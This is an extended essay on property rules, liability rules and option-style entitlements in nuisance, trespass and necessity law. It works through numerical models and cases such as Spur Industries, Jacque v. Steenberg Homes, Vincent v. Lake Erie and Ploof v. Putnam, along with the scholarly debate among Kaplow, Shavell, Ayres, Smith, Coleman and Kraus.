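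A put option is the right to force a sale at a fixed price. The 1972 table did not include it, but Madeline Morris in 1993 and Saul Levmore in 1997 extended the scheme to such rules, and Ian Ayres made options the basis of his book *Optional Law* (2005). Suppose a court lets the neighbours either insist on clean air or give it up and collect $50 from the polluter. The neighbours hold a put, because they can make the polluter buy. The law already does something similar when one person wrongfully keeps another's goods. The owner can often sue for their value instead of their return, which in effect forces the wrongdoer to buy them.

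A polluter can also hold a put. It would start with the right to pollute and could choose to stop and charge the neighbours a fixed amount.

To compare these rules, imagine one resident and one polluter who can't bargain. Clean air is worth between $0 and $100 to the resident, and the right to pollute is worth between $0 and $100 to the polluter, with every amount equally likely in each case. Each party knows only their own value, and the court knows neither.

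Under either property rule, the entitlement stays with the party the court gives it to. That party values it at $50 on average, so the average result is $50.

If the polluter may instead take the clean air for $50, it will do so only when polluting is worth more than $50 to it. That happens half the time, and in those cases polluting is worth $75 on average. The rest of the time the resident keeps the clean air, which is worth $50 on average. The overall average is half of $75 plus half of $50, or $62.50. A court that knew both values and always favoured the higher one would achieve about $66.70. The liability rule therefore achieves three-quarters of the possible improvement on a property rule, even though the court knows only the range of values for each party.

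All four option rules produce the same $62.50 when the price is $50, but they divide it very differently.

| Rule | Who chooses | Resident's average share | Polluter's average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule Two: polluter may buy the right to pollute | Polluter | $50 | $12.50 |
| Resident's put: resident may make the polluter buy | Resident | $62.50 | $0 |
| Rule Four: resident may buy an end to the pollution | Resident | $12.50 | $50 |
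| Polluter's put: polluter may stop and make the resident pay | Polluter | $0 | $62.50 |

A court can therefore decide who should be better off separately from who should make the decision. If it thinks the polluter is better placed to decide but deserves to be paid for stopping, it can give the polluter a put. But a put can make people pay for something they don't want. Under the last rule, a resident who hardly notices the smoke and values clean air at $5 would still owe $50 if the polluter decided to stop. This is probably one reason puts are much rarer in law than calls.

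### Who should have the option

The four rules tie only because the two parties' values are equally hard to estimate. Suppose instead that the polluter is an ordinary business whose accounts show that polluting is worth between $40 and $60 to it, while the resident's value could still be anywhere from $0 to $100.

If the polluter has the option at $50, it pollutes half the time, when polluting is worth $55 on average. The result is half of $55 plus half of $50, or $52.50, which is only slightly better than a property rule. If the resident has the option, she stops the pollution whenever clean air is worth more than $50 to her, and its average value in those cases is $75. The result is $62.50 again, close to the figure of about $62.70 that perfect information would produce.

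An option is useful because the chooser can act on information the court lacks. A polluter whose value is always close to $50 has little such information, while the resident may have a lot. The court should therefore give the option to the party whose value is harder for others to find out, and set the price by estimating the other party's value. Krier and Schwab had already proposed that courts look for the "best chooser".

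This is a point in favour of Rule Four in disputes between businesses and homes. The cost of moving a feedlot leaves receipts and contracts. The value of sitting on one's porch without flies does not, and the experts in *Boomer* differed roughly tenfold over what the dust had cost each owner. Had the New York court estimated Atlantic's cost of closing instead, it could at least have started from the company's books. (Businesses exaggerate too, of course. Spur's lawyer told the Arizona justices that moving the cattle would upset their "social patterns", and Webb's lawyer replied that he was more concerned about the social patterns of humans.)

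### Charging the average harm

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's "Property Rules Versus Liability Rules" (1996) makes the best-known case for liability rules of this kind. It argues for charging polluters the average harm, assuming that each polluter knows its own gain better than any judge does.

Let *h* be the average harm and *v* the polluter's gain, and suppose nobody can bargain. If a property rule protects the resident, the average result is *h*, whatever *v* is. If a property rule protects the polluter, the result is *v*, even when *v* is tiny. If the polluter may pollute on payment of *h*, the result is *v* when *v* is greater than *h*, and *h* on average otherwise. This liability rule always gives the larger of the two, so on average it can't do worse than either property rule. It does strictly better than both if *v* is sometimes above *h* and sometimes below it.

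The argument holds even when the court gets individual cases wrong. If the court sets damages at the average harm of $50, it will charge the polluter too little when the resident's loss is $90 and too much when the loss is $10. Neither property rule does better, because a court that doesn't know the resident's loss can't take account of it under those rules either.

The case for charging the average harm depends on the polluter's gain being unrelated to the harm. Suppose a feedlot makes most of its money in the hottest weeks of summer, when it also smells worst. It will choose to pay in the weeks when the average understates the harm, so charging the average will produce too much smell. The court could fix this by charging more in summer, but only if it knew about the pattern.

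### Do liability rules help people to bargain?

Nobody bargains in the model so far. Since 1972, the usual view had been that property rules are better when bargaining is easy, but Krier and Schwab asked in passing whether people could bargain just as well around a liability rule. Ian Ayres and Eric Talley went further in "Solomonic Bargaining" (1995), arguing that a liability rule can make bargaining easier.

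Their argument concerns the incentive to lie. Under a property rule, the resident can only sell, so she always gains by overstating what clean air is worth to her, while the polluter can only buy, so it always understates what polluting is worth to it. Some good deals fail because both sides misstate their values.

Under Rule Two with a price of $50, the resident might want the polluter to take her clean air or want to prevent it. If the air is worth $80 to her, she may pay the polluter not to take it. If it is worth $20, she may offer a discount to make sure the polluter goes ahead. If she claims a high value to get a better price, the polluter can ask her to prove it by paying for the air to stay clean. This makes exaggeration risky, and her choice of offer reveals whether she values the air at more or less than $50. Ayres and Talley thought of the liability rule as dividing the entitlement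 between the parties, as Solomon proposed to divide the baby, so that both have a reason to be candid.

Kaplow and Shavell replied the same year that Ayres and Talley had credited bargaining with an advantage the liability rule already had. In the numbers above, Rule Two does better than a property rule even without bargaining, so it may still be ahead after bargaining just because it started ahead. Kaplow and Shavell saw no general reason to think that bargaining itself would go better under a liability rule.

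A simple version of the example supports them. In it, the resident makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If a property rule protects her, she does best by asking for a price halfway between what clean air is worth to her and $100. If clean air is worth $20 to her, she asks for $60. Some good deals fail because she asks too much, but enough succeed to raise the average result from $50 to $62.50, which equals the average under Rule Two without bargaining.

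Under Rule Two, one offer adds nothing. Suppose clean air is worth $80 to her. If she makes no offer, she has an even chance of keeping it or getting $50, for an average of $65. If she offers the polluter $10 not to take it, every polluter with a value up to $60 will accept, including those who would not have taken the air anyway. She then has a 60 per cent chance of being left with $70 and a 40 per cent chance of getting $50, for an average of $62, so the bribe makes her worse off. A discount fails for a similar reason, because it also goes to polluters who would have paid the full price. She therefore makes no offer, and the result stays at $62.50.

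The two rules do equally well, but only the property rule needed bargaining to do so. This is only one way of bargaining, and a longer exchange of offers might produce the candour that Ayres and Talley describe. In their rejoinder, they accepted that the two advantages were distinct but maintained that liability rules could have both.

The question may not matter much in nuisance disputes. If the parties in Farnsworth's twenty cases are typical, hostile litigants seldom bargain after judgment under any rule, so the result without bargaining is the one that matters.

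### Fourteen thousand buyers

The model has one resident, whereas Sun City had about 14,000. With more residents, the court can estimate the total harm more reliably, because high and low values cancel out. If one resident's value lies between $0 and $100, a guess of $50 will typically be wrong by more than half the average. With 100 such residents, a guess of $5,000 for the group will typically be wrong by only about 6 per cent. The court's estimate of the polluter's costs does not improve in this way, because there is still only one polluter. So with many victims the option may belong with the polluter after all, as in Rule Two.

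This works only if the residents' values vary independently. If nobody knows whether the dust causes lung disease, the court may be wrong about all of them in the same direction, and adding more residents won't help.

Rule Four is also hard to use when there are many residents, because they have to raise the money together. If moving the feedlot cost $2 million, each resident's share would have been about $140. The first 29 owners to sue claimed that the smell had reduced the value of their homes by $1,000 to $8,500 each, so the purchase would have been a bargain. But anyone who refused to contribute would still have enjoyed the fresh air if the others paid. In December 1967 the president of the homeowners' association said that property worth more than $100 million was at stake, while the association's fund for experts and other lawsuit expenses held nearly $3,000. Although the fund was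 new and wasn't meant for buying a feedlot, its size gives little reason to think the residents could have raised $2 million.

Rule Four was workable in *Spur* because Webb could pay on everyone's behalf. Webb still owned the unsold lots and would gain from selling them. If it had sold the last house and left before the dispute came to court, there would have been no single party to hold the option. The rule that best uses the residents' private knowledge may therefore need someone other than the residents to exercise it. A developer knows what it can charge for a house but not how much the smell bothers the people already living there.

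### When the court guesses badly

Krier and Schwab's doubt about official valuation applies to every version of the option model, since a court has to set the price. They give liability rules a clear advantage in only one of the four combinations of good or bad bargaining and good or bad valuation, the one where bargaining is bad but the court's valuation is good. They call the combination where both are bad "hopeless".

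In the original example, the liability rule does better than a property rule even when the court's valuation is far off. If the court sets the price at $30 or $70 instead of $50, the average result falls from $62.50 to $60.50. At $10 or $90 it is $54.50, still above the $50 from a property rule. On these numbers, Krier and Schwab's doubt looks overstated.

But the tolerance comes from assuming that the two sides are evenly matched. Suppose that clean air is worth $80 to $100 to the resident, averaging $90, while its value to the polluter still ranges from $0 to $100. A property rule for the resident now gives $90, and a liability rule with an accurate price of $90 gives only 50 cents more. If the court mistakenly sets the price at $50, the liability rule gives $82.50, because the polluter takes the clean air half the time, usually when the resident values it more.

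A liability rule is therefore worth the risk of error when the court can't tell which side values the entitlement more. If one side clearly values it more, offering a choice reveals little, and offering it at the wrong price can do considerable harm. Market-price awards add to this danger because they tend to underpay owners, and errors in one direction don't cancel out over many cases.

The Arizona courts may have faced a lopsided case of this sort. Spur's lawyer, who had every reason to give a large figure, put the possible loss from moving at nearly $2 million. That is about $1,540 for each of the 1,300 lots that Webb said it couldn't sell for housing, before counting any benefit to the people who already lived in Sun City. Judge Chatwin could reasonably order the feedlot out without first asking whether Webb would pay for it. The Supreme Court's decision to charge Webb was then mainly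 about fairness to Spur, though it also gave later developers a reason to consider what the neighbours might cost them before buying cheap land.

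## Jacque v. Steenberg Homes: why consent is the usual rule

Steenberg Homes, a Wisconsin seller of mobile homes, had sold a home for a lot near Wilke's Lake, with delivery included in the price. The private road to the lot was under as much as seven feet of snow and had a sharp bend that the home could get round only on rollers. The easiest way in was across a field belonging to Harvey and Lois Jacque, an elderly couple who had retired from farming. Cement dust and cattle flies reach neighbours as a by-product of a business, but Steenberg wanted to use the Jacques' land on purpose, and it needed permission from only two people.

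Steenberg asked several times, and the Jacques always refused. In the 1980s they had lost property worth more than $10,000 to other neighbours through adverse possession, which lets someone who openly uses land for long enough become its owner. On the morning of the delivery, in February 1994, they showed the firm's assistant manager an aerial map to prove that the field was theirs. He asked how much money it would take. Harvey Jacque answered that it wasn't a question of money, and that the movers should follow the road. Two employees later testified that the manager then told them to get the home in any way they could, which he denied. The employees cut a path through the snow and hauled the home across the field.

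A sheriff's officer gave the assistant manager a $30 citation. Nobody proved any damage to the land, but a jury awarded the Jacques $1 in nominal damages, a token sum that recognises the violation of a right, and $100,000 in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The trial judge struck the $100,000 because a Wisconsin rule from a 1917 libel case allowed punitive damages only on top of compensation for actual harm. In 1997 the state's Supreme Court restored the award. Justice William Bablitch's opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes, Inc*, made an exception to the rule for intentional trespass to land.

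### A refusal worth one dollar

Bablitch took his main illustration from an 1814 English case. A stranger walks up and down in front of a gentleman's window, looks in while the gentleman is eating dinner, and offers him a halfpenny for all the harm done. A halfpenny may be a good estimate of the wear on the path, but if the stranger owed nothing more, the gentleman could not keep out anyone willing to pay that amount.

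Damages equal to the measurable harm would have given Steenberg a call option to cross the Jacques' field for $1. If clearing the road and using rollers would have cost the firm $800, it would have saved $769 by crossing the field for $31 ($1 in damages and a $30 citation). The Jacques' refusal would have changed neither what the firm did nor what it paid.

Steenberg's business was delivering homes, so it was likely to face the same choice again. Bablitch therefore wanted the penalty to exceed whatever the firm gained by trespassing. On these numbers, $800 would be enough if every owner noticed and sued. If only one in ten did, the penalty would have to be $8,000.

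The jury's figure is far above either amount, but an excessive penalty for a deliberate act does less harm than an excessive price for an accidental one. If courts charged careful drivers ten times the harm they caused, people would give up useful journeys. Steenberg could avoid the penalty altogether by staying on the road. (Someone who misreads a map can't avoid the risk so easily, but Bablitch stressed that Steenberg knew it had no permission. He was also punishing what he saw as deceit, so it is hard to say how much the firm would have owed for an open and polite trespass.)

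One objection to the large award is that Wisconsin's legislature had already set a maximum penalty of $1,000 for ignoring an order to keep off someone's land. Bablitch thought the legislators had not imagined a firm ploughing a route through a field and dragging a house along it. He also pointed out that hardly anyone would sue for $1, so without large awards most trespasses of this kind would go unpunished. An injunction was little use to the owners, who had only that morning to stop the delivery.

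The crossing saved money and left no measurable damage, so an economist might still ask what was wrong with it. *Property and Property Rules* (Smith 2004) notes that the Jacques refused partly because they mistakenly believed Steenberg might acquire a lasting right to cross. Better legal advice might have produced a deal. But the Jacques had not tried to extract a high price, so they were not holdouts in the Guidacres sense, and a property rule does not require owners to have good reasons for refusing. If it did, courts would have to examine the reasons for every refusal.

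### What a thief owes

Calabresi and Melamed considered a similar question that beginning law students ask about theft. If a thief values a stolen thing more than its owner does, why not charge the thief its value?

Thieves often get away with it, but that justifies only a higher price for those who are caught. If the police catch one car thief in four, a charge of $40,000 for a $10,000 car brings the thief's average cost back to $10,000, and anyone who values the car at more than that can still profit by stealing it. Calabresi and Melamed would make thieves pay more than the car's value even if the police caught every one.

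Their reason is that the official value is only an estimate. A court might price a car at $10,000 when it is worth $12,000 to its owner, who has looked after it and knows its faults. If a stranger who values it at $11,000 takes it and pays the $10,000, he gains $1,000 and she loses $2,000, so together they are $1,000 worse off. His payment shows that the car is worth more than $10,000 to him, but not that it is worth more to him than to her. If he needed her consent, she would turn down his best offer and keep the car.

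Calabresi and Melamed therefore add an "undefinable kicker" to the price of the stolen goods. Its purpose is to stop people from turning property rules into liability rules whenever they like, so it need not match anyone's loss. They would add it even when a court is sure the goods were worth no more than their price, because in most thefts nobody can be sure. The Jacques' $100,000 in punitive damages served the same purpose in a civil case.

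Pricing errors alone don't explain why liability rules are unsuitable for cars. Kaplow and Shavell's case for charging polluters the average harm showed that a liability rule for smoke can work well even when the court misprices individual losses.

### Why cars differ from smoke

According to Smith, Kaplow and Shavell favoured property rules for tangible things partly because many people can take the same thing, one after another. Anyone who walks past a parked car might want it, whereas usually only one factory, or a few, can pollute a given neighbourhood. Suppose that only one stranger in ten would pay $10,000 for the car. The chance that at least one of twenty passers-by would do so is 88 per cent, so the owner will probably lose it even if none of them values it as much as she does.

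Further takings will follow. Suppose several strangers value the car at $11,000. The first takes it and pays the owner $10,000. The second can take it from the first on the same terms and gain $1,000, and the third can then do the same to the second. The car is worth no more to the third stranger than to the first. If each taking uses up $300 in time and legal fees, three takings waste $900, on top of the $1,000 lost when the car left its owner.

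She also has a reason to take it back. The car is still worth $12,000 to her, so she can use her $10,000 in compensation to pay the official price and be $2,000 better off before costs. Another stranger can then take the car from her again. By contrast, a resident whose air is full of smoke usually has no way to take the clean air back.

Kaplow and Shavell's other reason was that owners and takers tend to value a thing for the same qualities. Suppose courts price every car of a certain model and age at $10,000. Half of these cars are sound and worth $12,000 to their owners and $11,000 to a stranger. The rest are worth $8,000 and $7,000. The price equals the cars' average value to their owners, but strangers will take only the sound cars, and each taking moves a car to someone who values it $1,000 less. Owners will also have less reason to repair their cars, because a repair makes a car more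 likely to be taken without raising the compensation.

Ian Ayres and J. M. Balkin later tried to defend the liability rule by proposing that the price rise with each taking, so that the takings work like an auction. Suppose the price starts at $10,000 and rises by $1,000 each time. A stranger takes a car for $10,000, the owner takes it back for $11,000, and nobody will pay $12,000 to take it again. The car ends up with the person who values it most, but she has lost $1,000 to the stranger. A rule like this would attract people who take things only to be paid when the owners take them back. Smith likewise thinks that even a single taker can extort money from an owner.

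Ayres and Paul Goldbart suggested adjusting the price to account for how takers' values vary with owners' values. In the example, any price above $11,000 would prevent the wasteful takings, but it would also prevent every other taking of these cars, as a property rule does. The court would have to learn how the values are related before it could set the price.

### Keeping off

Smith's own defence of property rules starts from what courts and strangers need to know. Bablitch quoted the legal philosopher Felix Cohen, who described property as anything to which a private citizen can attach a label, addressed to the world and endorsed by the state: "Keep off X unless you have my permission". Steenberg's movers could have obeyed that label without knowing whether the Jacques grew crops in the field, liked the view or did nothing with it. They needed to know only where the boundary was. (A website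 can post a similar notice for software to read.)

In *The Property/Contract Interface*, Merrill and Smith explain the difference between property and contract in terms of such information costs. A contract can be as complicated as the parties like, because it binds people who agreed to it and can study its terms, whereas any complication in a property right burdens everyone, including people who have never heard of the owner, because they are all bound by it.

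Smith calls the use of simple boundaries "exclusion". He contrasts it with "governance", in which rules regulate particular uses, for example by limiting how many animals each villager may graze on a common. Governance can be more precise, but someone has to measure what people do, and people adapt to whatever is measured, which makes these rules easier to get round than a rule to stay out. For instance, if a fishery limits each boat's catch by weight, the crew may throw small dead fish overboard to make room for more valuable ones.

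Under a liability rule, unlike a property rule, a court needs some idea of what the owner could do with the land in order to set a price. Smith gives the example of someone who buys land because she thinks a rock formation on it will attract tourists in twenty years. Suppose she paid $50,000, and a taker offers her $50,000 in damages the next day. To get more, she would have to convince a judge of a forecast that the market price doesn't yet reflect, and the judge would have good reason to suspect her of exaggerating. She could instead pay the taker not to take the land, but she would then share the reward for her idea with someone who contributed nothing to it. Either way, people would have less reason to look for such opportunities.

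Under a property rule, nobody has to decide now whether the tourists will come in twenty years. The owner will gain or lose depending on whether they do.

Kaplow and Shavell would reply that a court needs to be right only on average. Smith answers that an average requires a suitable class of cases. He relies on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. Courts see enough broken legs to have some idea of what one usually costs, but it is much less clear which cases they should average to price an unusual rock.

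Kaplow and Shavell also argued that property rules require more information than liability rules, because a court must decide which side values the entitlement more. That is true when a judge is choosing for the first time between a factory and its neighbours. In a trespass case, however, the law has already left the choice of uses to the owner, so the court decides whether the home crossed the boundary, not whether the delivery was worth more than an undisturbed field.

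Smith thinks the savings from this are often large, but calls that "empirical guesswork". His theory does predict, plausibly, that detailed rules about use will appear where a lot is at stake, as they have for pollution and for water in times of scarcity.

In *Making Coasean Property More Coasean*, Merrill and Smith base their argument even more openly on transaction costs. They say that if transactions cost nothing, the form that property takes would make no difference to efficiency.

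Schroeder and Carlson, in *Property and Information*, object that Smith explains things in the wrong order. He takes contracts for granted and treats property as the puzzle, but people can't trade until they own something. They have a point, but the order matters less for the choice of remedy, because a judge who agrees with them still has to decide whether a trespasser should owe $1 or $100,000.

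### Security of possession

Richard Epstein, a libertarian law professor, also defended property rules in "A Clear View of the Cathedral" (1997). On Smith's account, Epstein concluded that the danger of courts awarding owners too little was usually more serious than the danger of owners holding out. He therefore argued that property rules should be the norm, with liability rules limited to special situations such as emergencies and severe holdout problems.

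Security of ownership also affects investment. A farmer who might lose a field at an official price will hesitate to drain it or plant an orchard there. Supporters of liability rules reply that courts can include the value of sensible investments in the damages. That seems reasonable for drains, because receipts show what the owner spent, but it doesn't help an owner who invested on a hunch that tourists would come.

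For many libertarians, property is also a sphere of liberty that other people and the government may not enter. Smith thinks property rules reinforce this liberty because courts need not ask what owners are doing with their land, and would-be takers have less reason to pry. If the Jacques could have recovered only their actual loss, they would have had to explain to a jury why they minded a mobile home crossing an empty field and what their objection was worth. But each owner's freedom to exclude limits everyone else's freedom to move about, so the argument's appeal depends partly on whether one thinks the land is fairly distributed.

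During the gold rush, California briefly tried requiring payment instead of consent. Miners often wanted to dig on public land that farmers had already settled and improved. An 1855 statute let them enter and pay for the damage, once they had posted a bond in an amount set by three disinterested citizens. The judges of the state's Supreme Court worried about the effect on property in general, so they read the statute as narrowly as they could, then struck it down in 1860.

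Smith sees two possible explanations for the statute. Perhaps the miners were a powerful lobby that had obtained a favour to the farmers' detriment. Or perhaps mining really was the best use of most of the land, and the statute was a sensible way to avoid thousands of negotiations until people knew where the gold was. The second explanation shows how security for the person already in possession can leave everybody else worse off.

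### Where consent will not do

Consent can't govern everything, and accidents are the obvious exception. Carol Rose, another property scholar, thought that supporters of liability rules had generalised from accidents and contracts to property, where planning and investment matter more. One could equally accuse defenders of property rules of generalising from examples such as fields and cars.

Pollution is harder to classify. Kaplow and Shavell favour liability rules for it, but Smith points out that dust also interferes with someone's right to a thing, their land. He would give injunctions a larger role in nuisance cases. A larger role for injunctions is appealing when a factory has two neighbours, but it doesn't make bargaining easier when there are ten thousand.

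A right to exclude can also block a transfer that nearly everyone would think worthwhile. If the Jacques' field had been the only way to reach the lot, their refusal could have made the neighbour's land almost useless. Several western American states have laws for this sort of problem. An irrigator without access to a stream can get the right to run a ditch across someone else's land, and some landlocked owners can get a road. They must pay, and before starting work they must apply to officials and give the landowner a chance to object.

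The Jacques' farm, like Taney's house, was therefore under several rules at once, and their consent mattered much less against others than against Steenberg. An airline could fly planes over it without asking. The state could take a strip for a highway, however much the land meant to them. A driver who left the road in a blizzard to save his life could probably have crossed the field against their wishes and paid only for the damage.

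## Vincent v. Lake Erie: taking in an emergency

On 27 November 1905 the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a storm came in from the north-east. By the time the crew finished, at about ten that night, the wind had reached 50 miles an hour and was still rising. The crew signalled for a tug, but none could reach them, and shipping almost stopped until the morning of the 29th. They kept the ship tied up rather than cast off and let her drift, and they replaced each rope as it frayed or broke, sometimes with a thicker one, while the waves lifted her and threw her against the dock.

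R. C. Vincent and the dock's other owners sued the Lake Erie Transportation Company, which owned the ship, for $1,200. A jury gave them $500, and the Supreme Court of Minnesota (1910) upheld the award, with two judges dissenting. The dock owners had accused the crew of negligence, but the court thought keeping the ship tied to the dock was good seamanship. One witness, who had not been in Duluth that night, said the crew could have hauled the ship into a slip, and that at worst it would have been blown onto a soft, muddy bank. The court answered that the crew needed to use only ordinary care and didn't have to try every experiment someone might suggest.

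The company therefore had to pay, even though the majority in *Vincent et al. v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (O'Brien, 1910) said that prudent seamanship required the captain to do what he did. The majority reasoned that the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the expense of the dock. If the storm had disabled the ship as she entered the harbour and thrown her against the dock, the company would have owed nothing. The majority compared the case to one in which a crew ties up its ship with a valuable cable lying on the dock. The cable's owner could recover its value, however good the crew's reason for taking it.

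Judge Lewis, dissenting, thought the new ropes made no difference. The majority's reasoning implied that the company would have owed nothing if the crew had used the strongest ropes from the start, which he thought made no sense. He would have left the loss with the dock owners, because people who build a dock and contract with ships to use it accept the risk of storms. He was right that liability shouldn't depend on when the crew fetched the thick ropes. But the majority could have held the company liable without relying on the ropes, because the cargo was already ashore and the crew chose to keep using the dock when they knew the storm was damaging it.

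### When the owner says no

Nobody in Duluth had told the *Reynolds* to leave. The Supreme Court of Vermont had considered that situation in 1908.

Sylvester Ploof alleged that he was sailing on Lake Champlain with his wife and two children in November 1904 when a sudden storm put their sloop in danger. He said that he tied up at a dock on an island belonging to Henry Putnam, but Putnam's caretaker untied the boat, and the storm drove it ashore, wrecking it and injuring the family. Putnam argued that these allegations gave Ploof no case even if they were true. Writing for the court in *Sylvester A. Ploof v. Henry W. Putnam*, Munson (1908) rejected this argument and sent the case back for trial.

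Munson explained that entering someone's land out of necessity is not a trespass. A traveller may step off a blocked highway onto the field beside it, and people may go onto land to save goods from fire or water. The doctrine is especially strong when lives are at stake. In an old English case, a storm caught a barge carrying 47 passengers from Gravesend to London, and one passenger threw another's casket overboard to keep the barge afloat. The judges held that he had acted lawfully.

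They also held that the casket's owner had to bear his own loss unless the ferryman had overloaded the barge, which seems to conflict with *Vincent*. The Supreme Court of Minnesota suggested a way to reconcile the cases when it noted that nothing belonging to the dock owners had threatened the ship. The heavy casket, by contrast, added to the danger by weighing down the barge.

Ploof won $650 at the trial in 1909. Vogel (2001), in *Cases in Context*, looked into why the caretaker had behaved as he did. The Ploofs were a poor family of French-Canadian descent who lived on their boat and carried firewood around the lake. The owners of summer houses called them pirates, accused them of stealing, and sometimes chased them away with guns. The caretaker knew who they were. It's unclear how much the Ploofs stole, since the stories come mostly from people who disliked them. But even if the caretaker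 had good grounds for suspicion, they did not help Putnam, because the family needed the dock in a storm. In calm weather he could have refused them for a bad reason or no reason, as the Jacques could refuse Steenberg.

Together, the two cases create a limited privilege. Necessity removes the owner's right to refuse or resist, but people who deliberately use the property to save themselves or their own goods must pay for the damage they do. The danger has to make the use reasonably necessary, and the takers must not have caused it by their own carelessness. Putnam objected that Ploof might have tied up to some natural object instead of the dock, and Munson left that to be settled by the evidence. What the takers save should also matter more than what they damage. The privilege ends with the danger, so Ploof could stay only until the storm passed. Whoever faces the emergency, including an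 AI system, has to judge all this at the time, and a court can review the judgment only afterwards.

The right to take in an emergency does not depend on ability to pay. The Supreme Court of Minnesota mentioned theologians' view that a starving man may take the food he needs without guilt, and added that he would owe its value once he could afford it. A family living on a boat could therefore use the dock in an emergency as freely as a millionaire like Putnam.

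### What the $500 was for

The economic reason for letting the ship stay is simple. Suppose the *Reynolds* was worth $100,000 and had an even chance of being wrecked if it left. Staying was then worth $50,000 to the company and cost the dock owners $500. If the dock owners had been able to refuse, they could have asked for anything up to $50,000, because the crew had nowhere else to go, and the two sides might still have been arguing when the ropes broke.

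The duty to pay is harder to explain on efficiency grounds. On these figures the company gained $49,500 by staying and paying, and would have gained $50,000 by staying without paying, so the crew would have stayed either way. The duty to pay changes the decision only in closer cases. The owner of a small boat who would save $300 by staying, but do $500 of damage to the dock, will stay if it's free and leave if he has to pay. But Lewis's approach could deal with that case too, since a court could find it unreasonable to do $500 of damage to save $300.

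Charging everyone has the usual advantage of a call option, which is that the captain decides whether saving his ship is worth the damage. But the majority in *Vincent* seem to have had a simpler idea, that it is unfair to save your own property at someone else's expense.

### Is a claim to payment a right?

On the economic reading, the dock owners' right during the storm was a claim to a price. Coleman and Kraus (1986), discussing *Spur* in *Rethinking the Theory of Legal Rights*, thought that lawyers had overlooked a puzzle that also arises here. People usually think of a right to a thing as control over it. How can the law protect an owner's control by letting someone else take the thing at a price set by a third party?

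The classical liberal view, as Coleman and Kraus call it, is that a liability rule can't protect the owners' right to their dock. It protects the dock's value to them and may discourage some takings, but it gives them no say. The traditional economist's view is that a right guarantees only a certain level of welfare, so full payment gives the owners everything they were entitled to.

Coleman and Kraus reject both. In their theory, calling something a right only marks an interest or a liberty for special protection, and the mark has no content of its own. Property, liability and inalienability rules supply part of the content by setting the conditions for a legitimate transfer. Which of these rules a society should choose depends on what it wants its legal institutions to achieve. So the rules help to define a right, whereas Calabresi and Melamed had supposed that they protect one that already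 exists in full. Some rights give control and others only a level of welfare, but neither is part of what the word "right" means.

Payment can therefore make a taking legitimate, so that a fully compensated holder has no complaint left. When somebody takes without the agreement the law required, payment can repair some of the harm, but the taking remains wrong however much the taker pays. Coleman and Kraus think it plausible that Lake Erie's $500 made its use of the dock legitimate, but ludicrous to say the same of a drunk driver who compensates the person he ran into.

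The drunk driver is also Coleman and Kraus's best argument against the economist's view of rights. Economists want to condemn reckless driving because its harms outweigh its benefits. But if a pedestrian has a right only to a level of welfare, a driver who restores that level has not violated the right. To say that he has, the economist must accept that some rights are more than guarantees of welfare. Coleman and Kraus argue that Richard Posner's work commits him to a different response, that victims consent to what happened by accepting compensation. On that view, Vincent could have refused consent only by turning down the $500.

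Their theory solves the puzzle, but it makes rights rather easy to respect. If a right has whatever content the transfer rules give it, a law that let anyone take any house at the market price would fully respect homeowners' rights. Coleman and Kraus could reply that such a law gives homeowners the wrong rights, and that we should criticise it for that. They concede in a footnote that the dispute may just move to the question of which rights people should have, because someone can still insist that no right should ever be a right to compensation only. The dispute seems to belong there, since the meaning of the word "right" cannot settle whether ships may hold on to docks.

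An example they take from the philosopher Joel Feinberg poses a problem for their reading of *Vincent*. A hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty mountain cabin, burns the furniture to keep warm and eats the food in the cupboards. Feinberg thought that the hiker acts permissibly and owes the owner compensation. A common explanation is that he owes compensation because he infringes the owner's right, though with good reason. Coleman and Kraus answer that he may not have infringed the right at all, because payment may be all that it requires in a blizzard.

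But the blizzard, rather than payment, seems to make the taking legitimate, and the taking leaves the hiker with a debt. Suppose the hiker is penniless and knows he will never be able to pay. If payment made the taking legitimate, he would be wrong to burn a chair to stay alive. Hardly anyone believes that, and the Minnesota court's remark about the starving man suggests that the court didn't either.

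### Damages as repair

Ernest Weinrib and Arthur Ripstein, two legal philosophers at Toronto who draw on Kant, object to treating damages as the price of permission. In *The Idea of Private Law* (1995), Weinrib presents a lawsuit as a matter between two people, one of whom has done an injustice that the other has suffered. Damages correct that injustice as far as money can. They aren't meant to move resources to whoever values them most, a goal that has nothing in particular to do with these two people.

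Ripstein starts from the idea that nobody should have their body or belongings used as someone else chooses. He imagines a stranger who lets himself into your house while you are out, naps in your bed on his own clean sheets, and leaves no trace. You have lost nothing a court could measure, but he has used your house for his own purposes without asking you. A forced sale also puts your property to someone else's purposes without your consent, even though you are paid. Judge Jasen made this kind of objection in *Boomer* when he complained that the court was licensing a wrong.

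*Vincent* is the hard case for this view. If damages repair a wrong, what wrong had the crew done?

One possible answer is that the $500 was restitution, the return of a benefit that the company had obtained from other people's property. The example of the borrowed cable fits this well. The amount fits less well, because the company had saved a whole ship and paid only for damage to the dock. A defender of this view could say that the company took only the wear on the owners' dock, so it had to give back only the value of that wear.

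A different answer is that necessity suspends the owner's power to keep people out and changes nothing else. The dock still belonged to Vincent and his partners, and the company had no right to damage it without paying them. This answer fits the two decisions closely, but it requires accepting that a person can owe damages for doing the right thing.

*Ploof* may be even harder for a follower of Kant. Kant discussed a shipwrecked man who saves himself by pushing someone else off a plank. He thought the law could not usefully punish the man, but that necessity did not make the act rightful. If the same is true of docks, Ploof was a trespasser with a good excuse, and Putnam could have had him removed. The Vermont court held the opposite. One could reply that owning the dock gives Putnam control of it but does not entitle him to endanger a family's lives. That is sensible, but it makes the extent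 of his control depend on how badly someone else needs the dock. It also does not cover the *Reynolds*, since the majority spoke only of saving the ship and never mentioned a danger to the crew.

### Why not allow anything that is paid for?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick pictured a person's rights as a boundary and asked whether others may cross it if they compensate the person afterwards. He defined full compensation as whatever leaves the person no worse off than if the crossing had never happened.

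The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* points out that Nozick, though a libertarian, spends the chapter on this question apparently assuming that a right, by itself, gives only a claim to compensation. This assumption helped him argue, against anarchists, that a minimal state could, without people's consent, stop them from enforcing their own rights by risky methods if it compensated those it disadvantaged. He then looked for reasons why most other crossings of rights should require consent.

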